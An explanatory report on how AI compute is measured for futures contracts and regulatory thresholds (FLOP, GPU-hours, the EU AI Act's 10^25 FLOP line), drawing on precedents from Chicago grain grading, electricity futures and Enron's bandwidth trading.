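# Standard units of AI compute in futures contracts and regulatory thresholds

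## What do a compute contract and a compute threshold each need from a unit?

Compute is the processing power that people use to train and run AI models. The word means both a quantity of arithmetic and temporary access to the machines that perform it. Companies spend so much on compute that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of futures markets, describes a "multi-hundred-billion-dollar enterprise" in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026).

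Exchanges and lawmakers both now need a standard unit for compute, but they count different things. Exchanges want to list contracts on the price of compute, so that firms that rent or own computers can protect themselves against price changes. Lawmakers use the amount of compute that went into a model to decide which developers must take extra precautions.

### Operations, speeds and hours

An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and training or running one consists mostly of multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition of numbers with a fractional part is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. An amount of FLOP is a total, like a distance, while a chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform each second, written FLOP/s. Writers often use "FLOPS" or "FLOPs" for either, which causes a lot of confusion. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and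 Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with the A100, an older Nvidia chip that has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. Running for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

The A100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip that performs many simple calculations at once and supplies most AI compute. Discussions of a standard unit usually use its successor, the H100, as the reference chip. The H100's speed depends on precision, the number of bits it uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic less exact but lets the chip do more of it per second. NVIDIA's product page lists speeds for the H100 of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, 3,958 trillion at 8 bits, and 67 trillion at 64 bits, the precision that scientific simulations often need.

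The 16-bit and 8-bit figures are marked with an asterisk. In a datasheet for the same chip, NVIDIA (2024) explains that the starred speeds assume sparsity and are half as high without it. With sparsity, the chip skips multiplications by zero, which helps only when a model's parameters contain enough zeros in a suitable pattern. Without sparsity, the 16-bit peak of an H100 is about 989 trillion FLOP/s. A quoted speed can mislead by a factor of two or much more if it doesn't specify the precision and whether it assumes sparsity.

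Rental companies sell GPU-hours, not FLOP or FLOP/s. A GPU-hour is the use of one GPU of a stated model for one hour. An H100 running at its ordinary 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second for the full hour would perform about 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP. No real job reaches that total, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips. The share of peak speed that a job achieves is its utilization, and the customer pays for the full hour regardless of utilization.

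Anyone who wants to turn GPU-hours into FLOP has to supply these missing figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for it:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilization. One of the European Commission's worked examples is a language model that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilization of 50%, the product is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23. If the chips had actually run at 25%, they would have performed half as many operations for the same rental bill.

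Operations can be used for training or for inference. In training, a developer adjusts a model's parameters step by step using large amounts of data, usually on thousands of chips over weeks or months. In inference, someone runs the finished model to get an answer. A firm that rents an H100 for an hour may use it for either. But *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of existing legal compute thresholds, finds that they count training and that none deals with inference.

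### What a futures contract does with a unit

Customers who rent GPUs on demand can start and stop at any time, at a posted price. The rental company Spheron, for example, offers H100s on demand with per-minute billing and no contract (*NVIDIA H100 Specs*). Customers who reserve GPUs commit to a set amount of capacity for months or years, usually in return for a lower rate. Spot rental is cheaper because the provider is selling idle capacity and may take it back at short notice. In commodity trading, however, the spot price, or cash price, is the price of goods for delivery now rather than later. Both senses of "spot" appear in discussions of compute futures.

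Suppose a firm will need GPUs next spring and worries that rents will rise. It could sign a forward contract, a private agreement with one supplier on terms that suit them both. It could also buy a futures contract, which serves a similar purpose but trades on an exchange. The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* describes a futures contract as an agreement to buy or sell a commodity in the future at a price agreed at the outset. The exchange sets every other term in advance, so all contracts for the same goods and the same month are fungible, or interchangeable. A firm that no longer wants its contract can get out of it by selling an identical one to anyone, without going back to the original seller.

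Contracts still open at the end settle in one of two ways. In physical settlement, the seller delivers the goods to the buyer. In cash settlement, one party pays the other the difference between the agreed price and a reference price on the final day. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing capacity through an exchange poses practical difficulties.

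Cash settlement needs a reference price that both sides accept, and for compute that would normally be a price index. An index publisher collects transactions or quotes, keeps those that fit its definition of the goods, and computes a single figure from them by a stated method. The unit matters at the second step, because the publisher must decide which providers, regions and kinds of rental count as "an H100 for an hour" before averaging their prices. Under the CFTC's guidance, the resulting price must be reliable, public and timely, and must come from a market with enough trading to be hard to manipulate.

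Hedging means taking a position in futures that gains when one's ordinary business loses. The exchange operator CME Group has proposed a contract of 730 GPU-hours, one chip for one month, according to its product page, CME Group's *Compute Futures*. The proposal is still awaiting regulatory review. In an example with invented prices, a firm buys one contract at $2.50 an hour, or $1,825 for the month. By spring the index has risen to $3.00, so the contract pays the firm $0.50 × 730, or $365. If the firm's own provider also charges $3.00, its rent is $2,190, and after the payment it has spent the $1,825 it planned.

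If the provider charges $3.20 instead, the rent is $2,336, the contract still pays $365, and the firm spends $146 more than planned. The gap between the cash price and the futures price is the basis, and the danger that it changes unexpectedly is basis risk. According to *Basis Risk*, published by the futures market operator Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), this risk arises because the standard contract may expire on a different date from the sale the trader wants to protect, or cover goods that differ from the trader's own.

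Every futures market has some basis risk, and hedgers accept it as long as the contract tracks their own costs closely enough. How closely it does so depends heavily on the unit. In *Merrill Lynch v. Curran* (1982), the US Supreme Court described the origins of futures trading, explaining that the commodities had to be fungible and that exchanges then wrote standard terms for quantity, quality, time, place and payment, leaving only price to negotiate. The CFTC cites this passage in its request for comment, alongside its preliminary view that compute may not yet be fungible or standardized enough.

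### What a law does with a unit

A compute threshold is a quantity of compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Regulators use similar thresholds in many fields. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The best-known compute threshold is in the EU AI Act. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission and take on further duties, although the Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer may argue that the model does not belong in the regulated class.

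An H100 at 50% utilization performs about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million GPU-hours, or a little over three weeks on a cluster of 10,000 H100s.

Lawmakers use training compute largely because it is known early, even though their concern is harm. A developer knows how much compute a model took before releasing it, and can estimate the figure before training starts because it has to plan its GPU use. Capabilities can't be tested until the model exists, and the number of users is unknown until after release. A regulator that wants security measures in place during training, for instance to prevent theft of the model, has few other numbers available at that point.

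Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in compute and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a rate they call optimistic. A threshold in that range excludes most universities and small firms without having to define a small firm. The European Commission observes that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so a single threshold can reflect both.

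Heim and Koessler add that outsiders can check how much compute a developer used. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without needing to see the customer's data or model design. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on figures that developers report, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

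A compute threshold is of little use unless compute is related to danger. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting their data, a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more damage when someone misuses them or when they fail, in part because more people rely on them. Each of these relationships is approximate, and Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is only a crude proxy for risk. They would use a threshold as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, then base the choice of safety measures mostly on the tests that follow.

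*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from outside experts, lists similar strengths as well as weaknesses. Models for text, images and other kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold may need frequent revision. Compute also does not indicate how widely people will use a model. The report advises against using training compute as the only criterion.

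### Equal value and tracked risk

A contract needs units that buyers value equally. If a contract treats two GPU-hours as identical but a firm would pay more for one of them, the seller has a reason to deliver the worse one. In a cash-settled contract, the index drifts away from what the firm pays. The exchange can narrow the definition, say to one chip model in one region, but then fewer people have a reason to trade. A GPU-hour is equally useful as a traded unit whether it goes into a dangerous model or a harmless one.

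A threshold needs a quantity that developers can measure and that tracks risk well enough to justify a duty. Nobody buys or delivers the 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act, and the law does not depend on whether each operation was equally valuable to the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identifies three assumptions behind a threshold: that developers can measure or report the compute reliably, that the threshold separates higher-risk from lower-risk systems, and that it continues to do so as the field advances.

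The proposed contracts count hours of access to a named machine, while the laws count the floating-point operations (FLOP) that machines have performed or will perform for a particular model. Converting between the two requires a peak speed, a precision and a utilization rate, and people disagree about all three. Chips, number formats and rental terms vary so much that traders dispute what a standard unit of compute would be. It is unsettled whether this variety also weakens laws that count FLOP, or whether a count too uneven for trading can still be good enough for deciding whom to regulate.

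## How did grain become a commodity that could be traded unseen?

Loads of wheat differ in weight, dampness, dirt and damage, so until the 1850s American buyers examined a sample of each load before making an offer. By the end of that decade a New York merchant could order 5,000 bushels from Chicago by telegraph without seeing any of the wheat. Chicago's merchants had found a way to get buyers to accept unequal goods as equal, and anyone who wants to trade GPU-hours now faces the same problem.

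### From sacks to shared bins

In the older grain trade, according to William Cronon's history of Chicago and its hinterland, *Nature's Metropolis*, farmers and country storekeepers sent grain to market in sacks, by wagon or river boat. Each shipper's sacks stayed closed and separate from other people's until a miller or wholesaler looked at a sample and named a price. The shipper owned the grain for the whole journey and took the loss if the boat sank or the price fell.

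Unloading grain in sacks was too slow for the railroads. A freight car held about 325 bushels, and managers wanted it emptied quickly so they could reuse it. In 1848 Chicago got its first steam-powered grain elevator, a tall warehouse in which buckets on a moving belt lifted loose grain to the top, where workers weighed it and dropped it into bins. By 1857 the city had a dozen elevators, which together could hold more than four million bushels. Moving a bushel from a railroad car to a ship cost half a cent, while in St. Louis, where grain still travelled in sacks, the extra handling cost six to eight cents.

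The bushel had been a measure of volume, but elevators weighed grain, so from 1854 the Chicago Board of Trade, an association of local merchants, pressed for a bushel defined by weight. Its members could not agree whether a bushel of corn should weigh 56 or 60 pounds, and for several years Chicago had two sets of corn prices.

Ownership was a harder problem. Operators lost money on half-empty bins, so they wanted to mix grain from many farms, but then owners could not get back the grain they had brought. In 1856 the Board of Trade divided wheat into white winter, red winter and spring wheat, and set a quality standard for each. An owner who delivered spring wheat now got a receipt for a number of bushels, and anyone who presented the receipt got that quantity of spring wheat, though not the same kernels. Owners could sell their wheat by handing over the receipt, which might change hands dozens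 of times before any wheat moved.

### Grades, inspectors and mixing

Three categories were too few to separate clean wheat from dirty. Cronon cites an 1852 report, from before there were any grades, in which four farmers brought sprouted wheat, dirty wheat, wheat deliberately mixed with chaff, and good clean wheat to Chicago. All four got between 47 and 50 cents a bushel. When prices collapsed in 1857, more farmers stopped cleaning their grain or added oats and chaff for weight. Chicago wheat got such a bad name in New York that merchants passed it off as Milwaukee Club, a Wisconsin wheat that sold for five to eight cents more. One newspaper estimated that merchants were selling four times as much Milwaukee Club as Wisconsin had grown.

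The Board of Trade split spring wheat into three grades in 1857 and added a category called "Rejected" in 1858. By 1860 it had ten grades for wheat alone. Inspectors judged some criteria by eye, such as whether the kernels were plump, but used a scale for others. No. 1 spring wheat had to weigh more than 59 pounds a bushel and No. 2 from 56 to 59 pounds, and anything lighter was Rejected.

Elevator operators who applied the definitions could profit by grading a farmer's wheat too low. The Board tried inspectors employed by the elevators but gave that up. In 1860 it had its chief inspector hire a staff who charged a standard fee and could enter the warehouses. Most Board members both bought and sold grain, so the Board as a whole had little reason to favor high or low grades.

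Buyers in other cities could now rely on a name such as "No. 2 spring" instead of a sample. Merchants had long made "to arrive" contracts, which promised delivery by a certain date, and these became far more common. Speculators began to sell wheat they did not own, since they could buy receipts for it before the delivery date. In 1865 the Board adopted its first formal rules for futures, which fixed the grade, quantity and delivery date in advance.

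Wheat quality varied continuously, but the grades had fixed cutoffs, so a shipment an ounce too light could lose ten cents a bushel. Elevator operators learned to exploit this by mixing. In Cronon's example, an operator mixes 1,000 bushels of No. 2 wheat weighing 59 pounds per bushel with 1,000 bushels of Rejected wheat weighing 55. The result is 2,000 bushels weighing 57 pounds each, all of it No. 2. If No. 2 sells for ten cents more than Rejected, the operator makes $100. It is hard to say who was cheated, since the farmer had sold Rejected wheat at the Rejected price and the buyer of No. 2 got wheat that met the definition. Yet farmers and traders both thought mixing was dishonest, because the wheat people received under a grade drifted towards the worst that the grade allowed.

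More grades would leave less room for mixing, but they would also divide the market into smaller pieces, which are easier to corner. In June 1868 a group of traders bought futures for nearly a million bushels of No. 2 spring wheat while also buying up the wheat itself. Sellers who had to deliver No. 2 could get it only from the group. On the last day it sold for $2.20 a bushel, and five minutes after the contracts expired nobody would buy it at $1.85. For a while No. 2 had cost more than the better No. 1, and some desperate sellers bought No. 1 and had it graded down. The Board then allowed a panel to let cornered sellers deliver other grades, though its directors rarely used the rule.

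Farmers and traders also complained that the elevators gave short weights and issued receipts for grain that did not exist. A committee of the Board drafted the article of the 1870 Illinois constitution that required Chicago's elevators to publish their stocks every week and register their receipts, and banned them from mixing grades without permission. The Board's own inspectors then lost the public's trust. In January 1871 the Board suspended its chief inspector for passing off low-grade oats mixed with barley as No. 2 oats, apparently to please one of its directors. That year the legislature gave inspection to a state commission. By 1874, Cronon reports, New York, Montreal and other eastern ports accepted Chicago's grades without dispute. The grades had hardly changed, but buyers now had an inspector who did not answer to the merchants.

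State inspection did not produce uniform national grades. The US Department of Agriculture's *The Service of Federal Grain Standards* describes growing chaos in grading from the 1880s to the First World War, which hurt farmers and brought complaints from foreign buyers. Congress passed the US Grain Standards Act on August 11, 1916, to create uniform grades under federal supervision. The department wrote the grades, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Grain Standards Act*, state, local and private agencies did all the official inspecting under federal licenses until 1976. Grain is still graded under the Act, which Congress has extended through December 11, 2026, according to NGFA (2026), a trade association of grain and feed companies.

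### What a seller may deliver

Modern grain contracts allow sellers to deliver different grades of grain. The corn contract of the Chicago Board of Trade (CBOT), now part of CME Group, is for 5,000 bushels of yellow corn, according to CME Group's *Chapter 10 Corn Futures*. The buyer pays the contract price for No. 2, the standard or par grade, but a seller may deliver No. 1 at a fixed premium or No. 3 at a fixed discount. The federal definitions of these grades, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, a website that carries US regulations, are based mostly on quantities that an inspector can measure.

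| Grade | Least weight per bushel | Most damaged kernels | Most broken corn and foreign material | Price per bushel in the futures contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | 56 lb | 3% | 2% | 1.5 cents above contract price |
| No. 2 | 54 lb | 5% | 3% | Contract price |
| No. 3 | 52 lb | 7% | 4% | 2 to 4 cents below contract price |

No. 3 corn is discounted two cents if it fails the No. 2 standard for either damage or broken corn, and four cents if it fails both. No corn may contain more than 15% moisture.

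The seller chooses the grade, and will deliver whichever is cheapest after the premium or discount. Suppose the futures price at expiry is $4.50 and corn sells locally for $4.53 for No. 1, $4.50 for No. 2, and $4.43 for No. 3 with both defects. A seller who buys No. 1 to deliver receives $4.515 for it and loses 1.5 cents a bushel. With No. 2 the seller breaks even. With No. 3 the seller receives $4.46 and gains three cents a bushel, or $150 on the contract.

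Every seller would therefore choose No. 3. Buyers can work this out as well, so they will not pay $4.50, and the futures price falls to $4.47, where delivering No. 3 no longer earns anything. In general, if P is the local price of a grade and A its premium (or, as a negative number, its discount), the futures price F at expiry should be

F = the smallest value of P − A among the grades a seller may deliver

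Here the three values are $4.515, $4.50 and $4.47. Traders call the grade with the smallest value the cheapest to deliver. If No. 3 sold for $4.47 instead of $4.43, its value would be $4.51, and No. 2 would become the cheapest to deliver. Most traders close their contracts without delivering anything, but the futures price still follows the cheapest grade to deliver because any seller could deliver it.

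If the premiums and discounts matched the market exactly, sellers would not care which grade they delivered. But the exchange fixes them in advance, while market prices move every day. Before March 2019 the discount on No. 3 was 1.5 cents, according to an earlier version of the rules that CME Group filed with the CFTC. Under that rule the futures price in the example would have dropped to $4.445, or 5.5 cents below the price of No. 2, and the contract would have been a poorer hedge for a farmer with No. 2 corn.

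The contract treats location the same way. Corn in Chicago is worth less than corn further down the river system, which is closer to the export terminals near New Orleans. The contract names the stretches of river where a seller may deliver and sets a premium for each, from nothing in Chicago to 16.25 cents a bushel around St. Louis. The St. Louis premium will rise to 24 cents from the March 2028 contract. Allowing several grades and places increases the supply of corn that sellers can deliver, which makes a corner like the one in 1868 harder, but buyers do not know exactly which corn they will get, or where.

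Oil and gas contracts use other measurements, chosen for what buyers do with the fuel. Refiners get more gasoline and diesel from light crude oil, and they have to remove the sulphur, so the main US oil contract, for 1,000 barrels delivered at Cushing, Oklahoma, sets a range for density and allows at most 0.42% sulphur by weight. Most buyers of natural gas want heat, and the heat in a cubic foot depends on which gases are in the mixture. The US benchmark gas contract is therefore for 10,000 million British thermal units of heat, delivered at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana. A GPU-hour is more like a cubic foot of gas than a unit of heat, since the work a customer gets from it depends on the chip and the job.

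### When wheat futures and wheat prices came apart

When a grain contract expires, its price should be close to the cash price at the delivery point. If the futures price were much higher, traders could profit by buying grain and delivering it, which would close the gap. From 2005 to 2010, the gap often remained. On July 1, 2008, the expiring Chicago wheat contract closed at $8.50 a bushel, while wheat in Toledo, Ohio, one of the delivery points, cost $7.18.

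Adjemian, Garcia and colleagues (2013) measured how unusual this was in a USDA report, *Non-Convergence in Domestic Commodity Futures Markets*. Chicago wheat futures expired on average 10.8 cents above the Toledo price from 1986 to 2005, and 49.2 cents above it from 2005 to 2010. The gap for corn grew from 1.8 cents to 18.2. Hedgers can allow for a steady gap, but an erratic one adds to their basis risk. Even so, the average number of contracts outstanding roughly doubled compared with the five years before.

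The report traces the gap to a storage fee. A buyer who takes delivery of Chicago wheat gets a shipping certificate, which can be exchanged for the grain at any time. Until then, the holder pays a daily fee to the warehouse company that issued it, and the exchange caps that fee. After good harvests, grain filled the warehouses and the market price of storage rose above the cap. Anyone who wanted wheat in two years' time could then pay less for storage by holding a certificate than by buying wheat and storing it.

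In one of the report's examples, storage costs 10 cents a bushel per month, but the fee is capped at 5 cents. A certificate therefore saves its holder 5 cents a month, and if people expect that to last for 24 months, it is worth $1.20 more than the wheat. Warehouse companies won't issue certificates for less, because they have to store the grain at a loss. Futures buyers receive certificates, so the futures price also ends up $1.20 above the cash price, without any manipulation.

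Many people at the time blamed index funds, which had bought large amounts of grain futures for investors who wanted exposure to commodity prices. Adjemian and colleagues rely on a statistical test by three of the report's four authors, who had also devised the storage explanation. In that test, grain stocks were the most important factor in changes in the gap, and the funds' holdings had no significant effect. Adjemian, Garcia and colleagues (2013), in *Solving the Commodity Markets' Non-Convergence Puzzle*, also give evidence that does not depend on the model. Rice prices jumped too, although index funds held little rice, while livestock prices rose much less, although the funds were most concentrated there. Others thought the cause was that Chicago and Toledo were no longer on the main wheat trade routes, but that had been the case for decades before the gap opened.

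The exchange's main remedy was a variable storage rate, which let the cap move and took effect with the July 2010 wheat contract. The exchange compares the price difference between the two nearest contract months with the full cost of holding a certificate between them, including interest. If the difference averages at least 80% of that cost, the cap rises by a tenth of a cent per bushel per day, or about three cents a month. If it averages 50% or less, the cap falls by the same amount, down to a minimum. At the first check the average was 134.6%, according to CME Group's *Higher Premium (Storage) Rates Triggered in July for Wheat* (2010), and the cap rose from 0.165 to 0.265 cents a day. CME Group's *No Change Triggered in Wheat Premium (Storage) Rates in July* (2011) shows that by June 2011 the cap had reached 0.665 cents a day, or about 20 cents a month, which was four times the original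 cap.

Futures and cash prices converged again, though probably not only because of the variable storage rate. In CME Group's *The Impact of Variable Storage Rates on Liquidity of the Deferred Month* (2010), the exchange's own economist attributed part of the improvement to changes in the wheat market. The trade magazine Feed & Grain lists other reforms from 2009, including new delivery points in Ohio and a stricter limit on vomitoxin, a poison that a fungus produces in wheat. In *Recent Convergence Performance of Futures and Cash Prices* (2013), Hoffman and Aulerich conclude only that the exchanges' changes as a whole appear to have helped since 2011.

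Because the storage rate is variable, traders pricing wheat for delivery a year or two ahead now have to guess what the storage fee will be. The exchange has kept the system for wheat and is raising the minimum cap to 0.265 cents a day after the December 2026 contract expires. CME Group (2024) justified the increase by citing rising storage costs.

Adjemian and colleagues also considered settling grain futures in cash against a price index. Futures would then match the index at expiry by definition, so certificates and storage fees could not push the two apart. But someone would have to decide which prices belong in the index, and the researchers thought it simpler to correct the storage fee.

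## How is electricity standardized when it cannot be stored?

Wheat can be stored, although Chicago's wheat contract went wrong over the price of storage. Power plants have to generate electricity at almost the instant someone uses it. Batteries can now carry some of it from midday to the evening, but not from spring to summer. Companies still trade power on standard terms for delivery months or years ahead. Electricity is a closer precedent for compute than grain is, because nobody can save an idle GPU-hour and sell it later.

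### A uniform product with thousands of prices

A megawatt (MW) is a rate of supply, much as FLOP/s is a rate of computing. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount supplied by one megawatt sustained for an hour, and it does not have to be inspected or graded. Edison Electric Institute's *Master Power Purchase & Sale Agreement* (2000), a standard contract for wholesale trade in the United States, defines energy in one line as three-phase alternating current at 60 cycles per second, measured in megawatt-hours. All the generators on a grid run in step at that frequency, and transformers convert between voltages, so a buyer cannot tell whether a megawatt-hour came from a coal plant or a wind farm.

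The price of this uniform product can change enormously within a day. *Derivatives and Risk Management in Energy Industries*, a 2002 report by the US Energy Information Administration, explains that grid operators run the cheapest plants first and add costlier ones as demand grows, so costs stay fairly flat until the system nears its limit and then climb steeply. Most consumers pay a fixed rate, so they have no reason to cut back when power is scarce. In 1998, hot weather and plant breakdowns drove the price in the Midwest from an average of $25 per MWh to more than $7,500 for a short time on a single day. From 1996 to 2001, the average annual volatility of power prices, a measure of how widely they swing, was between 304% and 436% at four trading points, compared with 78% for natural gas and about 38% for both crude oil and corn.

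Prices also differ by place because transmission lines have limited capacity. When the lines into a city are full, expensive plants nearby have to run while cheaper ones elsewhere stand idle. Sellers cannot route power around the congestion, because electricity spreads over every path open to it. A sale of 100 MW from one company to another therefore also loads the lines of neighbors who have no part in the deal. By 2002, PJM, which runs the grid in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland and some neighboring states, was calculating separate real-time prices for about 2,000 points.

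Nobody could run an active market in 2,000 separate goods, so traders use hubs, which are groups of representative points with a common reference price. The Energy Information Administration counted more than 166 potential hubs in the United States, but a dozen trading points had handled over 85% of the trade. A factory away from a hub can still hedge there, but it takes on basis risk. The agency's report found only a weak relationship between prices at the major hubs and prices nearby.

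### What a power contract fixes

The Edison Electric Institute, an association of US utilities, organized the drafting of the master agreement with a group representing energy marketers. The work took eighteen months, according to *Using the EEI-NEM Master Contract to Manage Power Marketing Risks* (Katz, 2000), which argues that power traders need precisely defined common products to control their risks. Two companies sign the agreement once and can then make each trade by telephone, because they only need to settle the product, quantity, delivery point, delivery period and price. The form is still in use. MCE, a public electricity supplier in California, was considering signing one with a J.P. Morgan company in September (MCE, 2026).

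A power contract usually states the quantity as a constant rate during certain hours, which means that the total depends on the calendar. One example is NYMEX's *PJM Western Hub Real-Time Peak Monthly 50 MW Futures* (2009). NYMEX is the New York Mercantile Exchange, now part of CME Group, and Western Hub is PJM's main trading hub. The contract covers only peak hours, which run from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. on weekdays other than certain holidays. Its size is therefore

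MWh in the month = 50 MW × 16 hours × number of peak days

A 50 MW block would deliver 800 MWh each peak day. It would total 16,000 MWh in February 2027, which has 20 peak days, and 18,400 MWh in March, which has 23. At $60 per MWh, the March block would cost about $1.1 million, and each $1 change in the price per MWh would be worth $18,400 to the buyer or the seller.

Power at other hours is a different product and needs its own contract, such as NYMEX's *PJM Western Hub Real-Time Off-Peak Calendar-Day 5 MW Futures* (2009). Nodal Exchange's *Contract Specifications* include a still narrower one, for 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. every day. The exchange also lists a contract that adds the cost of congestion at one named point to the energy price at Western Hub, for companies whose costs depend on that point. Each refinement reduces basis risk for some traders but splits trading among more contracts, as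 extra grades did in Chicago.

The remaining term is firmness, which determines who bears the loss when the power does not arrive. The Edison Electric Institute's agreement offers several degrees of firmness.

| Product | When the seller may fail to deliver without paying damages |
|---|---|
| Firm (No Force Majeure) | No outside event excuses the seller |
| Firm (LD) | An unforeseen event outside the seller's control makes delivery impossible |
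| Unit Firm | As above, or the power plant named in the contract breaks down |
| System Firm | As above, or the utility system named in the contract has an emergency, or a transmission line fails |
| Non-Firm | At any time, for any reason |

LD stands for liquidated damages, meaning compensation that the parties agree on in advance. Here they agree on a formula:

damages = (replacement price − contract price) × MWh not delivered

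Suppose a seller promises 800 MWh for one peak day at $40 per MWh but fails to deliver, and the buyer finds a replacement at $100 per MWh. The seller owes the $60 difference on each MWh, or $48,000, so the buyer in effect still pays $40 per MWh. If the replacement costs less than $40, the seller owes nothing. Under Firm (LD), the seller is not excused because its supply failed or because someone else offered more money.

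Firm power is thus backed more by the seller's money than by any particular generator. A trading company can sell it without owning a power plant, as long as it can buy replacement power or pay damages. Promises from sellers with good credit are therefore nearly interchangeable, and buyers do not need to know which plant is running.

One product in the agreement gives the seller a choice similar to a grain seller's choice of grade. The seller promises to deliver power "into" a named grid and chooses each day which connection to use. The buyer must then arrange transmission from there. About four pages of the agreement cover who pays when that transmission is unavailable, a problem that does not arise with wheat.

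### From physical delivery to a published average

NYMEX began trading two electricity futures contracts on March 29, 1996. They differed only in where the seller had to deliver, which was the California-Oregon border for one and the Palo Verde switchyard in Arizona for the other (Stoft, Belden and colleagues, *Primer on Electricity Futures and Other Derivatives*, 1998). Each was for 2 MW during 16 peak hours on each of 23 days, or 736 MWh. Before approving the contracts, the CFTC asked for comments on whether their terms matched customary practice and whether there would be enough power to deliver (*New York Mercantile Exchange Proposed Electricity Futures Contracts*, 1995). The border contract ended the first day at $8.33 per MWh and the Palo Verde contract at $11.45 (Los Angeles Times, *Electricity Futures Trading Opens With Roar*, 1996).

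Traders bought and sold 45,000 contracts in 1996 and 113,000 in the first eight months of 1997. But by 1999 the usual trade in the cash market was 25 MW, and hedgers using 2 MW contracts had to choose between 24 and 26 MW. CFTC's *Proposed Amendments to New York Mercantile Exchange California-Oregon-Border and Palo Verde Electricity* (1999) explains that NYMEX proposed to halve the contract to 1 MW so that 25 contracts would match the usual trade exactly. The exchange also wanted wider limits on daily price moves, because the existing limits could stop futures prices from following the cash market.

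Electricity futures failed even with better contract sizes. Trading almost vanished in the last quarter of 2000, and in February 2002 NYMEX decided to delist all of its electricity contracts. The Chicago Board of Trade and the Minneapolis Grain Exchange also suspended theirs.

The Energy Information Administration attributes the failure mainly to the market for electricity itself. Utilities had built their networks to serve their own territories, with little spare capacity to move power between regions. Rules varied from state to state and kept changing, and only about ten hubs had active markets with clear prices. California's wholesale market, which lay close to both of the original delivery points, broke down in 2000 and 2001. The report also mentions the bankruptcy of Enron, an energy company and leading trader, but that came a year after futures trading collapsed and can explain little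 of the collapse.

Physical delivery was another burden for electricity exchanges. Stoft and colleagues describe the paradox that traders trust a futures price only if delivery is dependable, but once it is, they rarely use it, and typically only about 2% of contracts end in delivery. The exchanges had to maintain this rarely used mechanism even though delivering electricity requires booking transmission and matching schedules hour by hour.

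After the delisting, NYMEX returned with contracts that needed no delivery. Mondo Visione's *NYMEX to launch financially settled monthly, weekly and daily PJM electricity futures* describes contracts that settle in cash on the average peak-hour price at Western Hub. PJM already calculates those prices to settle generators' and buyers' bills, so the exchange could use an existing index from an organization that does not trade on the outcome. ICE now lists a rival contract on the same average for up to 110 months ahead.

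But cash settlement does not guarantee that anyone will trade. In October 2023 CME Group removed eight electricity futures in which nobody held a position, including several for Palo Verde (CME Group, *Delisting of Eight (8) Electricity Futures Contracts*, 2023).

### Pricing without storage

Storage links the future price of most commodities to today's price. Stoft and colleagues give an example with oil at $16 a barrel. Someone who needs oil in six months can buy it now and store it for a total of $17.80, including $0.80 in lost interest and $1.00 for the tank. If a futures contract for that date costs $18.00, a trader can sell the contract, buy and store the oil, and deliver it for a guaranteed profit of $0.20. These trades push the two prices together.

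Traders cannot buy electricity in April and store it for August, so a low April price does not limit how high the August price can go. The price in a forward contract therefore depends on what people expect for August and on how much they will pay to avoid the risk of being wrong.

*Equilibrium Pricing and Optimal Hedging in Electricity Forward Markets* (Bessembinder and Lemmon, 2002) models how forward prices form when power cannot be stored. Power prices are skewed, usually moderate but occasionally very high. Suppose a retailer buys power at $30 in 19 hours out of 20 and at $630 in the twentieth, for an average of $60. If its customers pay a fixed rate, it may be willing to pay $65 in every hour to avoid the $630 price, so the forward price can exceed the expected spot price. In the model, this premium grows when expected demand is high or hard to predict. When expected demand is low and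 demand risk is moderate, the forward price falls below the expected spot price. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that the premium is greatest in summer.

Because electricity cannot be stored, its futures are useful for hedging but unreliable as forecasts. *The Price of Power*, a later study, likewise found that payment for risk was a very important part of forward prices, at least while the market was immature. The lack of storage also makes a mistaken price harder to correct. A grain trader who thinks the futures price is too high can sell futures, buy wheat and store it for delivery, but a power trader has to bet that the price will fall.

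### Enron's attempt with telecom bandwidth

In May 1999 Enron announced that it would trade bandwidth, the capacity of a communications line to carry data, as CNNfn's *Enron to trade bandwidth* (1999) reported. Unused bandwidth, like unused power, cannot be stored for later. A deal could take months to negotiate, and Enron hoped standard units would cut that to seconds. Its first contract was for a 45-megabit-per-second DS-3 line between New York and Los Angeles, according to InternetNews' *Enron Opens Bandwidth Commodity Trading Service*. Global Crossing, a network operator, sold the capacity in December 1999.

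In bandwidth trading, the equivalent of a hub was a pooling point, a switch in a major city that both buyers and sellers connected to. *Bandwidth as a commodity* (Richards, 2001) counted 13 that Enron had set up in the United States. Enron also traded on its own account, so the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers administered the pooling points.

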